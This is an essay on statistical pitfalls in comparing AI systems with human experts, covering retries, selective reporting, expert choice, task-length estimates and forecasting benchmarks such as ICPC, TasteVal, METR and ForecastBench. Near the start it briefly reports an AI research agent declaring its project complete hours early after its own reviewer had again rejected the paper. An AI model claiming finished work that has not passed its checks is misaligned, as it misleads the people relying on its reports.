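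A time limit alone can decide the result. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of web research, limited people to 12 minutes per task because several kinds of agent needed about that long, and the people's scores fell substantially. The experts who wrote the reference answers had typically worked in sessions of one to two hours.

Even with an equal limit, one side may use less of it than the other. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of its time on average and Claude Fable 5.1 used 65%. Stopping too early is a weakness that should count against an agent that has to work alone. It matters less if the claim is about what the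 agent can do when somebody tells it to keep going.

### The 2025 ICPC finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading programming contest for university students. At the 2025 finals in Baku, teams of three had five hours and one shared computer to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11.

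OpenAI's system did not win by submitting more often. The blogger Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. That makes 20 submissions, compared with 21 for St. Petersburg on the final ICPC scoreboard (2025).

The gap is wider on first submissions. St. Petersburg solved only four problems on the first try, and the University of Tokyo solved nine, the most of any team. With one submission per problem, OpenAI's system would have dropped to 11 and still come first. Human teams would have checked their work more carefully under that rule, but they would have had to be nearly perfect to catch up.

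OpenAI's system chose its submissions using a signal available without an answer key. According to *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* (Crouse, 2025), GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model each attempted the problems several times, and the experimental model decided what to submit. OpenAI has not said how many drafts the two models wrote, so the 20 official submissions are a poor guide to the total effort.

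Wrong answers carried only a weak penalty. Each one added 20 minutes to a team's time if the team later solved that problem, but time mattered only between teams that had solved the same number of problems. OpenAI's eight wrong answers therefore added 160 minutes to its time but did not lower its rank. A system that retries many more times can exploit this. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) claims fourth place and a gold medal for a model that solved ten of the same problems after the event. Eight of the ten took up to 100 submissions each, and the other two took more. No human team made more than 29 submissions in the entire contest. Only three teams had solved ten or more problems, so a system that solved ten would come fourth at worst, however many wrong answers it submitted.

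OpenAI chose the contest before it knew how its system would do. It sent a team to Baku and held a dry run a week before the contest. Google also took part, and its Gemini system solved ten problems, which would have put it second among the university teams (Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). Reporting the better of two AI systems introduces some selection, but even the weaker one reached gold-medal level.

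### AtCoder and the choice of contest

The Japanese site AtCoder runs heuristic contests, in which programs earn points for good solutions to problems too hard to solve perfectly. Competitors see a provisional score and keep improving their programs. In the ten-hour final of 2025, OpenAI's model finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, whose score was 9.5% higher (GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?*).

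An AI first won one of these contests in December 2025, when ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, beat 804 human participants in a four-hour event. The agent made 4,773 calls to language models, which cost about $1,300 in total. It wrote several programs at once, selected the best ones and used the results to write more, so again it used a signal it would have in practice.

However, ALE-Agent had entered several contests and won only this one. In May, it had come 21st among more than 1,000 people. Choosing a contest after seeing the results involves the same arithmetic as pass@*k*. An agent with a 10% chance of winning each contest has a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten. Sakana AI published the agent's record alongside the win, including an overall rating that would rank it 66th among active users. That rating is a better guide than the win to how ALE-Agent would do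 in its next contest.

Trying many programs was also not enough to win, and ALE-Agent needed a way to learn from its attempts. Wizwand's *Scheduling on AtCoder Heuristic Contest ahc058 (official leaderboard)* (2026) lists a score for the best of 25,600 programs from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. That score is 9% below the top human's, which ALE-Agent beat by less than 0.1%.

The 2026 finals leave much less room for selection. The contest page, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), advertised a match between the finalists and an OpenAI agent, so both the entrant and the contest were fixed in advance. Competitors could resubmit without penalty after a five-minute wait, but only their last valid submission counted, and AtCoder tested it on new inputs not used in the provisional ranking. OpenAI's agent won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers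 at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Psyho's guess that the humans would have needed at least a few more days to match it.

OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where programs must be exactly right. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300. Retries may have mattered more here than at the ICPC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system was still stuck on the two hardest problems after two hours and multiple attempts. Without the 5,000 points from those two problems, it would have scored 3,300, less than the runner-up. But everyone could retry under the same rules, which added five minutes per wrong attempt and used that time only to break ties. The humans also had the same seven hours, and none solved the last of the five problems.

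### What a matched budget requires

People who defend counting an AI's retries correctly point out that humans also retry and test their work. At the ICPC finals, the judges accepted 887 of 1,877 submissions, so more than half of what the world's best student programmers submitted was wrong. A comparison that allowed only first answers would test a way of working that neither humans nor AIs normally use.

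This defense covers retries under the same rules for everyone, but it doesn't justify comparing one run by a person with the best of an AI's eight runs, picked by the hidden grader. The same mismatch can reverse the order of two AI systems. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra averaged 44.2%, ten points behind Claude Fable 5.2, but the best of Astra's eight runs averaged 58.3%, nearly four points above Fable's ordinary result. Human experts would also score higher if they did each task eight times and only their best result counted.

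Both sides should therefore get the same number of official submissions, the same feedback and the same penalties, and evaluators should summarize repeated runs the same way for both. For agents that ran three times, *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, takes the three most recent eligible runs and reports the one with the median score, so nobody can pick a favorite. It also warns that a single run isn't enough to rank agents that are only a few points apart.

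NVIDIA's entry at IOI 2026 closely matched the conditions human contestants faced. Ficek and colleagues made their design choices using the 2025 problems, then ran the system once, live, on the new ones, with the contestants' time limit, their 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. It scored 535.4 points, against 498.3 for the best human. Five later runs of a simpler version averaged 521.7, so the lead was not just one lucky run, although the lowest of the five scored 495.0, just below the top contestant.

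Computing power was the large remaining difference. The system wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem before choosing its 50, using as many as 760 GPUs at once, and Ficek and colleagues caution that the two sides did not have equal resources. The comparison is a fair test of which side scores more under the contest's rules. A claim about which is cheaper would need to set a budget in money, because the price of an attempt can vary widely. On OWE-Bench, one attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $235, enough to pay for about 170 attempts by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

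## Which experts the AI is measured against

Luck inflates the best result in a group of people, as it does in a group of AI systems. A study that tests ten experts and compares the AI with whoever scored highest has chosen its comparator after seeing the scores, which biases the comparison against the AI.

Suppose ten experts each answer 100 questions, and each would get 75% right in the long run. The standard error of each score is 4.3 percentage points, and the highest of the ten scores averages 1.54 standard errors above the experts' true performance, or about 82%. An AI with a true accuracy of 78% is three points better than every one of these experts, yet on average it scores nearly four points below the top scorer. If the errors are independent, it scores lower than the top scorer about three times in four. Recruiting more experts increases the top score further, to about 86% on average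 with 100 experts.

### Average, median and best

Real experts differ in skill, so the table below gives expected scores for the ten equally skilled experts and for ten whose true accuracies vary around 75% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, the same as the chance error.

| Comparator | Equal experts | Unequal experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 75% |
| Median score | 75% | 75% |
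| Best expert, named in advance from an earlier 100-question test | 75% | 80% |
| Best expert, found afterwards | 82% | 84% |

An AI that beats the average score would do better, on average, than an expert picked at random. But a few very weak experts can pull the average below most experts' scores. If nine experts score 80% and one scores 30%, the average is 75%, so an AI that scores 78% beats the average but loses to nine of the ten. The median score, 80% here, avoids that problem. The median score is not the same as the score of the experts' median answer, which combines their judgments and is usually harder to beat.

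Beating the expert named in advance as the best supports a claim that matters in practice, because an employer who wants the strongest person has to choose on past results. In the unequal group, the best expert's true accuracy is about 82%, but the top score averages 84%. An AI with a true accuracy of 83% would be better than all ten experts but still tend to finish behind the top score. Losing to whichever expert scored highest on the test is therefore weak evidence that the AI is worse than the best expert.

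### Experts chosen for past success

Experts chosen for an excellent record tend to do less well afterward because of regression to the mean. In the unequal group, the expert who scored 84% would average 80% on the next 100 questions.

This biases a comparison only if the researchers reuse the old score. An AI with a true accuracy of 82% would seem to lose to the old score of 84%, but if the AI and the same person both answered new questions, the AI would win by two points on average.

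Superforecasters earned their title by finishing in roughly the top 2% of a forecasting tournament over a year. Tetlock and Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next. If the results had been pure luck, only about 2% would have. But the organizers put superforecasters on teams together after the first year, so help from strong teammates may have hidden some regression to the mean.

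Metaculus chooses its professional forecasters for their past accuracy and their habit of explaining their reasoning clearly. In early 2025, ten of them answered 96 new questions that 45 bots also faced, and they took the first ten places. If everyone had been equally skilled, with independent luck, the chance of that result would have been about one in 29 billion. The ranking used total points, which hurt bots that skipped questions, and a bot might have come ninth if the ranking had used average scores. Even so, the professionals' skill clearly carried over to new questions. A contest against bots can't show how far they regressed relative to other people. The bots have improved since then, and four made the top ten in the similar ranking for summer 2026.

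### TasteVal and the best attempt on each task

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares the AI with the best expert on each task, chosen after the results are known. The benchmark measures how well a person or an AI picks experiments and learns from them, on eight machine-learning tasks. The participant describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out. Everyone gets the same agent and up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor.

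Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with an average of three, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the human baseline needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the AI reaches in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first among the models, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

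The human baseline uses the best of about three attempts at each task, while each model's result is the average of six runs. If three attempts are equally good apart from luck, the best will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above their mean. Using eight tasks makes the baseline less noisy but doesn't reduce this excess, because the selection is repeated on each task. The baseline is even more selective than a best of three because, at each score, it uses the least computing that any of the task's experts needed to reach that score, so it can combine the fastest parts of several people's work. Opus 5.5's advantage over a typical recruit is therefore probably larger than 2.3.

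The best of three people usually scores well below the best in the field. The top scorer among *k* people drawn at random does better, on average, than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the population they came from, which is 75% for three people and 67% for two. Opus 5.5 beat a score at roughly the 75th percentile of a strong pool. That is impressive, but a headline saying it beat the best human experts would overstate the result.

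There is some selection on the AI side too, because Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models. Three others also scored above the human baseline: Claude Fable 5.1 at 1.72, GPT-6 Astra at 1.60 and Claude Opus 5.0 at 1.29. These three results all have intervals that include 1, and they don't independently confirm the Opus 5.5 result, because a weak set of experts would have raised all four multipliers.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval for Opus 5.5 by resampling the tasks and the model's runs but not the experts, so it treats the experts' results as fixed. Resampling the tasks captures some of the experts' luck, since an unusually good human attempt lowers the AI's multiplier on that task, but it can't correct for the consistent advantage of always taking the best attempt.

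The size of the lead also depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores and ignored how quickly each side reached them, Opus 5.5 was ahead by only 14%, with an interval from 1% to 31%.

The experts may have been held back by the unfamiliar setup. A monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing, which suggests they were still learning how to instruct the coding agent. However, rejected experiments used none of the computing budget, and the experts had a large financial advantage, since their attempts cost $9,123 each on average, enough for about 32 runs by Opus 5.5.

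### Finished work as the human standard

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures AI agents against work that professionals have already delivered. The agents received 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and web games. Evaluators compared each result with the human version and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

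Most of the human work came from freelancers who sold samples of past projects, for $41 each on average. The 358 people recruited had done an average of 89 previous jobs on the platform Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues began with 550 projects and kept only those in which the human had successfully completed the job. The freelancers probably also offered work they were proud of.

The comparison includes only jobs that a freelancer completed acceptably, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. Suppose freelancers do acceptable work on 80% of the jobs they take. Excluding the other 20% makes an AI that also succeeds on 80% of jobs appear 20 points worse than the freelancers, even though they perform equally well. Hiring a second freelancer for each brief and judging the new work the same way as the AI's would measure the human success rate on these jobs.

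This hardly mattered in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%, but it matters more now that Anthropic has reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That figure can't be read as 41% of the human level, because the typical freelancer's score on these projects is unknown and could be well below 100%.

Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs, which made the set of projects harder overall. They also excluded work that requires a team or conversations with a client, and that exclusion may have helped the AI.

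Mazeika and colleagues also reviewed every AI success for mistakes, but checked only 50 randomly chosen projects for cases where evaluators had wrongly failed the AI. They found no such cases, which still leaves room for an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best automation rate at the time.

### Failed human runs in METR's task lengths

METR measures AI ability in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software tasks and tested AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. If the human times are all underestimated, the horizon will be too.

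On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts (about 51%) succeeded. Kwa and colleagues discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single slow run than an ordinary average does.

Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two completed times is 2.8 hours. If the third person would have finished in 16 hours, the mean for all three would be 5.0 hours. Leaving out the third person makes the task look shorter, so an AI that completes it gets less credit.

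A contributor to METR's task suite raised this problem in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The people METR timed had an incentive to drop tasks when stuck, and METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, so slow workers were less likely to record a time that counted. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that different engineers seem to have succeeded on different tasks. The scale would then be based on the best engineers for each task, much like the human baseline in TasteVal, and would understate AI horizons relative to METR's average engineer.

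In a January note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) agreed that leaving out failed human attempts biases its estimates of task length downward. Survival analysis, a set of methods for cases where observation stops before the event occurs, would lengthen the estimates by treating a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and counting those failures would overcorrect.

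Other choices raise the time horizon. METR timed people who were new to each task, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that professionals who know the context would probably be faster. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

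Chance variation in human times also makes the strongest models look better than they are. Some tasks have long measured times only because the people who tried them happened to be slow, so models that succeed on them get too much credit. This is the winner's curse again, applied to tasks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

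| Choice in METR's method | Effect on AI horizons | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out failed human runs | Too short | Not measured |
| Geometric instead of ordinary mean | Shorter | An ordinary mean would make task lengths about 25% longer |
| Timing newcomers instead of insiders | Longer | Factor of 5 to 18 on METR's own code |
| Chance error in human times | Too long for the best models | About 30%, possibly 0 to 60% |

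A horizon can thus be too short relative to an average contractor and much too long relative to someone who knows the code. The growth of horizons over time is more reliable than any single value, because METR uses the same human times for every model. But most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths rather than timed human runs, and a consistent error in those estimates could distort the recent trend.

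### Percentiles depend on the population

A percentile is the share of a population that scored lower, so the same score can have different percentiles in different populations. The Metaculus bot that came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup also ranked 33rd among the 54 regulars. That put it in the top 61% of regulars but the top 3% of all participants, because the other 1,076 people all ranked below it.

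When an earlier bot came 25th of 617 in the early 2025 Cup, Metaculus cautioned that this did not make it as good as a 95th-percentile human on a typical question. A program can easily answer every question and update often, and both earn points. Luck also contributed, since a single question lifted the bot from 34th place to 25th.

An AI's percentile among all participants can improve while its performance against serious competitors gets worse. The Metaculus bot that came 23rd in the fall 2025 Cup was in the top 4% of all 539 people and the top 55% of 42 regulars. The spring bot placed better among all participants but worse among regulars. The number of participants had doubled by then, mostly through people who took part only occasionally.

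A well-known earlier case involves the bar exam, which Americans must pass to practise law. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that the 90th percentile came from comparing the score with results from a February sitting in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February have failed it the previous July, and they score well below the usual level. Martínez kept OpenAI's reported score and changed the population:

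| Population | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th | – |
| July test takers | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last row is the relevant comparison for a claim that GPT-4 matched qualified lawyers, since people who fail the exam can't practise. Compared with those who passed, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor on the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's written work. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. Studies that compare AI with "doctors" or "programmers" involve the same choice of population, which matters because trainees and senior specialists can differ widely.

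### What studies report about their experts

Readers can judge a human baseline only if they know who the people were and how they worked. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between humans and AI reliably, even though researchers often describe models as superhuman. They drew on measurement theory to recommend ways of designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, and turned these recommendations into a checklist for planning studies and writing them up.

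*HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 of them include a human baseline, and of those only one mentions a time limit and only one gives the screen resolution. Without these details, a low human score could mean that the questions were hard, that people had to rush, or that they couldn't see the image clearly.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, addresses selection more directly by recommending that developers state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also justify their choice of human figure if it is neither an average nor the same kind of summary as the AI's figure. Comparing the best human attempt with an average of AI runs, as in TasteVal, would need such a justification. Publishing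 each expert's score on each task would help even more, because readers could then calculate the average, median and best scores themselves.

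## When AI systems and experts answer different questions

Suppose a group of experts answers 100 hard questions and gets 60% right. An AI gets 55% right on the same questions and 90% right on 300 easy ones that the experts never saw. The AI's overall score is (55 + 270)/400, or 81%, so it appears to lead by 21 points, although it trailed by five points on the only questions both sides answered. A longer test with the same mixture of questions would give the same false result, because the error comes from comparing scores on different questions, not from chance.

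### Using only shared questions

A paired comparison avoids this error by using only the questions that both sides answered. It subtracts the experts' score from the AI's score on each question, then averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of shared questions.

Pairing also reduces noise, because a question that is hard for everyone lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Suppose the experts and the AI are both right on 50 of the 100 hard questions, only the experts are right on ten, only the AI is right on five, and neither is right on 35. The standard error of the five-point gap is then 3.8 points. If the two scores came from separate tests, the standard error would be 7.0 points, and reducing it to 3.8 would take more than three times as many questions.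 Even with pairing, a five-point gap on 100 questions could easily be due to chance.

The method works only if the shared questions are typical of the ones the claim is about and neither side's success influences which questions they share.

Related questions also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. Many of the answers would be yes if the disease spread, and nearly all would be no if it didn't. Metaculus therefore proposed weighting each question in a group of *N* logically related questions by log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Three related questions then count as 1.5 independent ones, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. Metaculus acknowledged that the formula is a convention, but treating those 64 questions as independent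 would make the standard error far too small.

### A bot that ranked both 40th and first

The same Metaculus tournament shows how much a ranking can depend on the questions. The tournament gave bots more than 300 yes-or-no questions between July and October 2024, and Metaculus paid ten professionals to forecast on 100 of them. In late September, a simple bot called mf-bot-3 ranked 40th among the bots but first among them in head-to-head scores against the professionals, where it was one of only two bots with a positive score.

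Part of the explanation is a question about whether "Rockstar" would win a music award. The median bot gave this a 62% chance and mf-bot-3 gave it 1%. When "Rockstar" won, mf-bot-3 lost 383 points, enough to lower an average over 100 questions by almost four points. But Metaculus had not asked the professionals this question, so it didn't count in the head-to-head comparison.

Leaving it out was fair in that nobody knew the outcome when Metaculus chose the professionals' questions, but it removed useful evidence about the bot. Metaculus noticed that its own bots did very well more than 90% of the time and made catastrophically bad forecasts on a few questions. A few dozen shared questions can easily include none of these rare failures, and then the paired score makes the bot look too good.

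Metaculus attributed most of the difference between the two rankings to noise. The 95% interval for mf-bot-3's average lead over the professionals ran from −14 to 28 points, so the bot could have been much worse than them. Because mf-bot-3 was also the best of dozens of bots, Metaculus planned to judge AI by a team of bots chosen for their performance on other questions. That team lost to the professionals by a significant margin of 11.3 points per question.

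### Skipped questions

Contestants who choose which questions to answer can improve their scores without improving their forecasts. Suppose an AI would get 80% right on finance and 50% on politics, while experts would get 75% on both. If the AI answers only the finance questions, a paired comparison, which scores both sides on the same questions, puts it five points ahead. On a test with equal numbers of finance and politics questions, it would be ten points behind. Pairing corrects for skipping when both sides avoid questions that are hard for everyone, but not when one side avoids questions on which it is weaker than its opponent.

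The simplest remedy is to make everyone answer every question and to fill any gaps with a default. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *ForecastBench*. They replaced a missing forecast with 50% on dataset questions and with the crowd's forecast on market questions. The crowd's forecast is a generous default because it is hard to beat, but they accepted that so that nobody would gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the market websites. The best models answered every question, so the defaults didn't affect them.

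### Questions that resolve early

A forecasting contest can also unintentionally select questions by their outcomes. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions that ask whether something will happen within ten years, each with a 20% chance of a yes. A question can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only when the ten years are up. After one year, about two questions will have resolved, both as yes.

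A forecaster who correctly gave every question 20% has a Brier score of 0.64 on the two that have resolved yes, while one who gave 50% scores 0.25 and leads the rankings. After ten years, with about 20 yeses and 80 noes, the first forecaster leads with 0.16 to the other's 0.25. Early scoring therefore favors people who overestimate how often things happen. It doesn't favor all overconfidence, since someone who gave every event a 2% chance would score even worse early on.

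Restricting the comparison to shared questions doesn't remove the bias from questions that resolve early, because both sides' scores come from the same skewed selection. The remedy is to count a question only after its scheduled end date, even if the answer is known sooner. Metaculus did this in its 2024 analysis, although its public leaderboard at the time still included questions that had resolved early.

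### Humans tested on part of SuperGLUE

Language benchmarks had a cruder version of the problem. SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of ten language tests, published human scores, and the best AI systems soon beat them on six of the ten. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that on almost every test, the systems had answered all the questions while the humans had answered only a sample.

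| Test | Questions humans answered | Share of the test set | Human score | Best of five leading systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3% | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 500 | 16.6% | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 300 | 21.4% | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC | 166 | 100% | 81.8 | 89.6 |

The samples were random, so they didn't favor either side, but small samples are noisy. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best system led by 3.4 points, and the standard error of the human score is about 3.1 points. The organizers could have reduced this noise by scoring the systems on the same 100 questions, which the systems had already answered.

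The largest lead in the table is on MultiRC, a reading test. The humans answered the whole set, so different questions can't explain that lead. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that pay may have been a factor, since nobody reported what the annotators earned and low pay can lead to careless work. All these systems are long out of date, but the comparison would have been just as weak with better ones.

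### Questions chosen by who got them right

Benchmark designers often test questions on people or models and then keep only some of the questions. If they report scores from that same trial, the selection biases the scores.

Experts in the relevant field answered about 65% of the questions correctly in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. AI companies usually report results on a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond, which mainly contains questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The experts' score rises to about 81% on this subset. It falls short of 100% because some questions qualified even though one reviewer first answered wrongly and then accepted the official answer.

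Some of that increase is legitimate, because agreement between experts helps remove faulty questions. But the filter is also more likely to keep questions on which the experts guessed well. In 2024, OpenAI had a new group of experts with doctorates answer the Diamond questions, and they scored about 70%. The groups may have differed in skill or effort, but a drop is expected when new people answer questions that were selected partly because others got them right. The best models passed both figures long ago, so the choice of figure now affects only the size of the AI's lead.

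Filtering against a model has the opposite effect. Suppose a model always gets the same 40% of questions right and has an even chance on each of the rest, so its true performance is 70%. If the designers test it once and keep only the questions it got wrong, its score on them is zero. On a second try it would get about half of them right, because it has an even chance on every question that remains. Both figures underestimate its ability on the original kind of question, and human experts who took the filtered test would have an unfair advantage over it.

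Tedeschi and colleagues describe a benchmark called Dynabench, where people study a model's answers and write new questions aimed at its weaknesses. Models scored far below humans on one such test, about images. These tests are good for finding what a model can't do, but a human lead on them is weak evidence of who would do better on ordinary questions.

### Adjusting for difficulty

When two sides share few questions or none, researchers can try to estimate how hard each question was. The usual model for this, which statisticians call two-way fixed effects, is

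score of forecaster *i* on question *j* = *a*ᵢ + *q*ⱼ + chance error,

where *a*ᵢ is the forecaster's skill and *q*ⱼ is the question effect, the amount by which that question raises or lowers everybody's score. A computer finds the values that fit all the scores best. In the opening example, the AI scored 35 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones. The model therefore predicts that the experts would have scored 95% on the easy ones, and it puts them five points ahead, as the paired comparison did.

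That prediction depends on easier questions helping everyone equally. If the easy questions involved looking up statistics, they might have raised the AI's score by 35 points and the experts' by only 20. The experts would then have scored 80%, ten points below the AI, and the adjustment would hide a real strength of the AI.

Experts and an AI model that answered different questions can be compared through a third party that answered both sets. Suppose experts beat an old model by five points on one set, and a new model beats the old one by six points on the other. The new model then appears to be one point better than the experts. But language models know less about current events as their training data ages. If the old model had lost three points for that reason between the two tests, the new model would be two points worse than the experts. The combined estimate also has more chance error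 than either comparison. If each comparison has a standard error of two points, the combined estimate has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

### ForecastBench in 2024

ForecastBench needs an adjustment of this kind because it compares the newest AI systems with people who made their forecasts in July 2024. Its dataset questions are built from templates and require forecasts up to ten years ahead. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Its market questions come from the prediction platforms Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The overall score gives the two kinds of question equal weight.

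In the 2024 round, Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days to forecast 200 questions. Each person started alone with 20 questions chosen at random. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. Each question received about eight forecasts, and their median was the human answer.

In this first comparison, the superforecasters and the models answered the same questions. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.122. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

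The models also answered a larger set of 1,000 questions, half of which asked about combinations of two events. On market questions, GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.113 on the set that superforecasters also answered and 0.069 on the larger one. The superforecasters scored 0.074. Comparing 0.074 with 0.069 could have led someone to claim that GPT-4o beat superforecasters, but its error on the shared questions was about 50% larger than theirs. The combination questions probably account for much of the difference between GPT-4o's two scores. They ask for the probability of each of the four possible outcomes of two events, and three of the four are always false, which makes low Brier scores easier to get.

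### How the benchmark compares 2024 with 2026

The later AI systems never answered the superforecasters' questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ranked GPT-4.5 just behind the superforecasters in October 2025, but the two had answered no questions in common, and the institute said it had inferred the gap between them entirely through other models.

For dataset questions, the institute uses the two-way model above. It leaves out models more than a year past the end of their training data, which limits the problem of aging models. For market questions, it takes each forecast's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the market gave 70% to an event that happened and a forecaster gave it 80%, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.04, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than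 the market. Comparing two forecasters this way is fair if each one's advantage over the market would be the same on the other's questions.

In March 2026 the benchmark also changed its published scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, defined the Brier Index as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%,

so that higher is better and answering 50% to everything scores 50%. At that time the superforecasters had 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%.

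Adjusted scores on this index are hard to compare over time. To convert an adjusted market score to the index, the benchmark first adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, and that average changes as new questions resolve. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) showed that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their adjusted score stayed the same. The leading AI's index rose only from 75.8 to 76.6, but on April's scale August's leader would have scored about 81.5.

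### The parity claim

By July 2026 the gap had apparently closed. The institute's report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, tested whether the leading systems differed from the superforecasters in overall accuracy. The one-sided p-values, which count only chance gaps in the observed direction, were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

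As with Metaculus's statistical tie, this doesn't show that the two sides are equal. To show that, the institute would have to decide the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The institute was fairly careful about this in its report, warning that the intervals overlapped substantially, that the results could shift as more questions resolved, and that the extrapolation from 2024 was becoming less reliable over time.

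Earlier claims of parity on the same benchmark had not lasted. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of the four had dropped below the superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. We would expect this from the winner's curse. In a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster predicted that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." By July, however, 17 submissions were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, which is harder to attribute to a few lucky entries.

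### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. Its main objection, published in *Not So Fast* eight days after the institute's report, is that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024. People may well have improved since then, partly by using AI. In one experiment cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasters 24% to 28% more accurate. The benchmark can therefore support a claim about superforecasters as they worked in July 2024, but it provides little evidence about those with current tools.

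Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss and revise theirs. The complaint about working alone is somewhat overstated, since the second half of the exercise allowed discussion. But the exercise had only eight forecasts per question, and the company typically uses at least 16 people.

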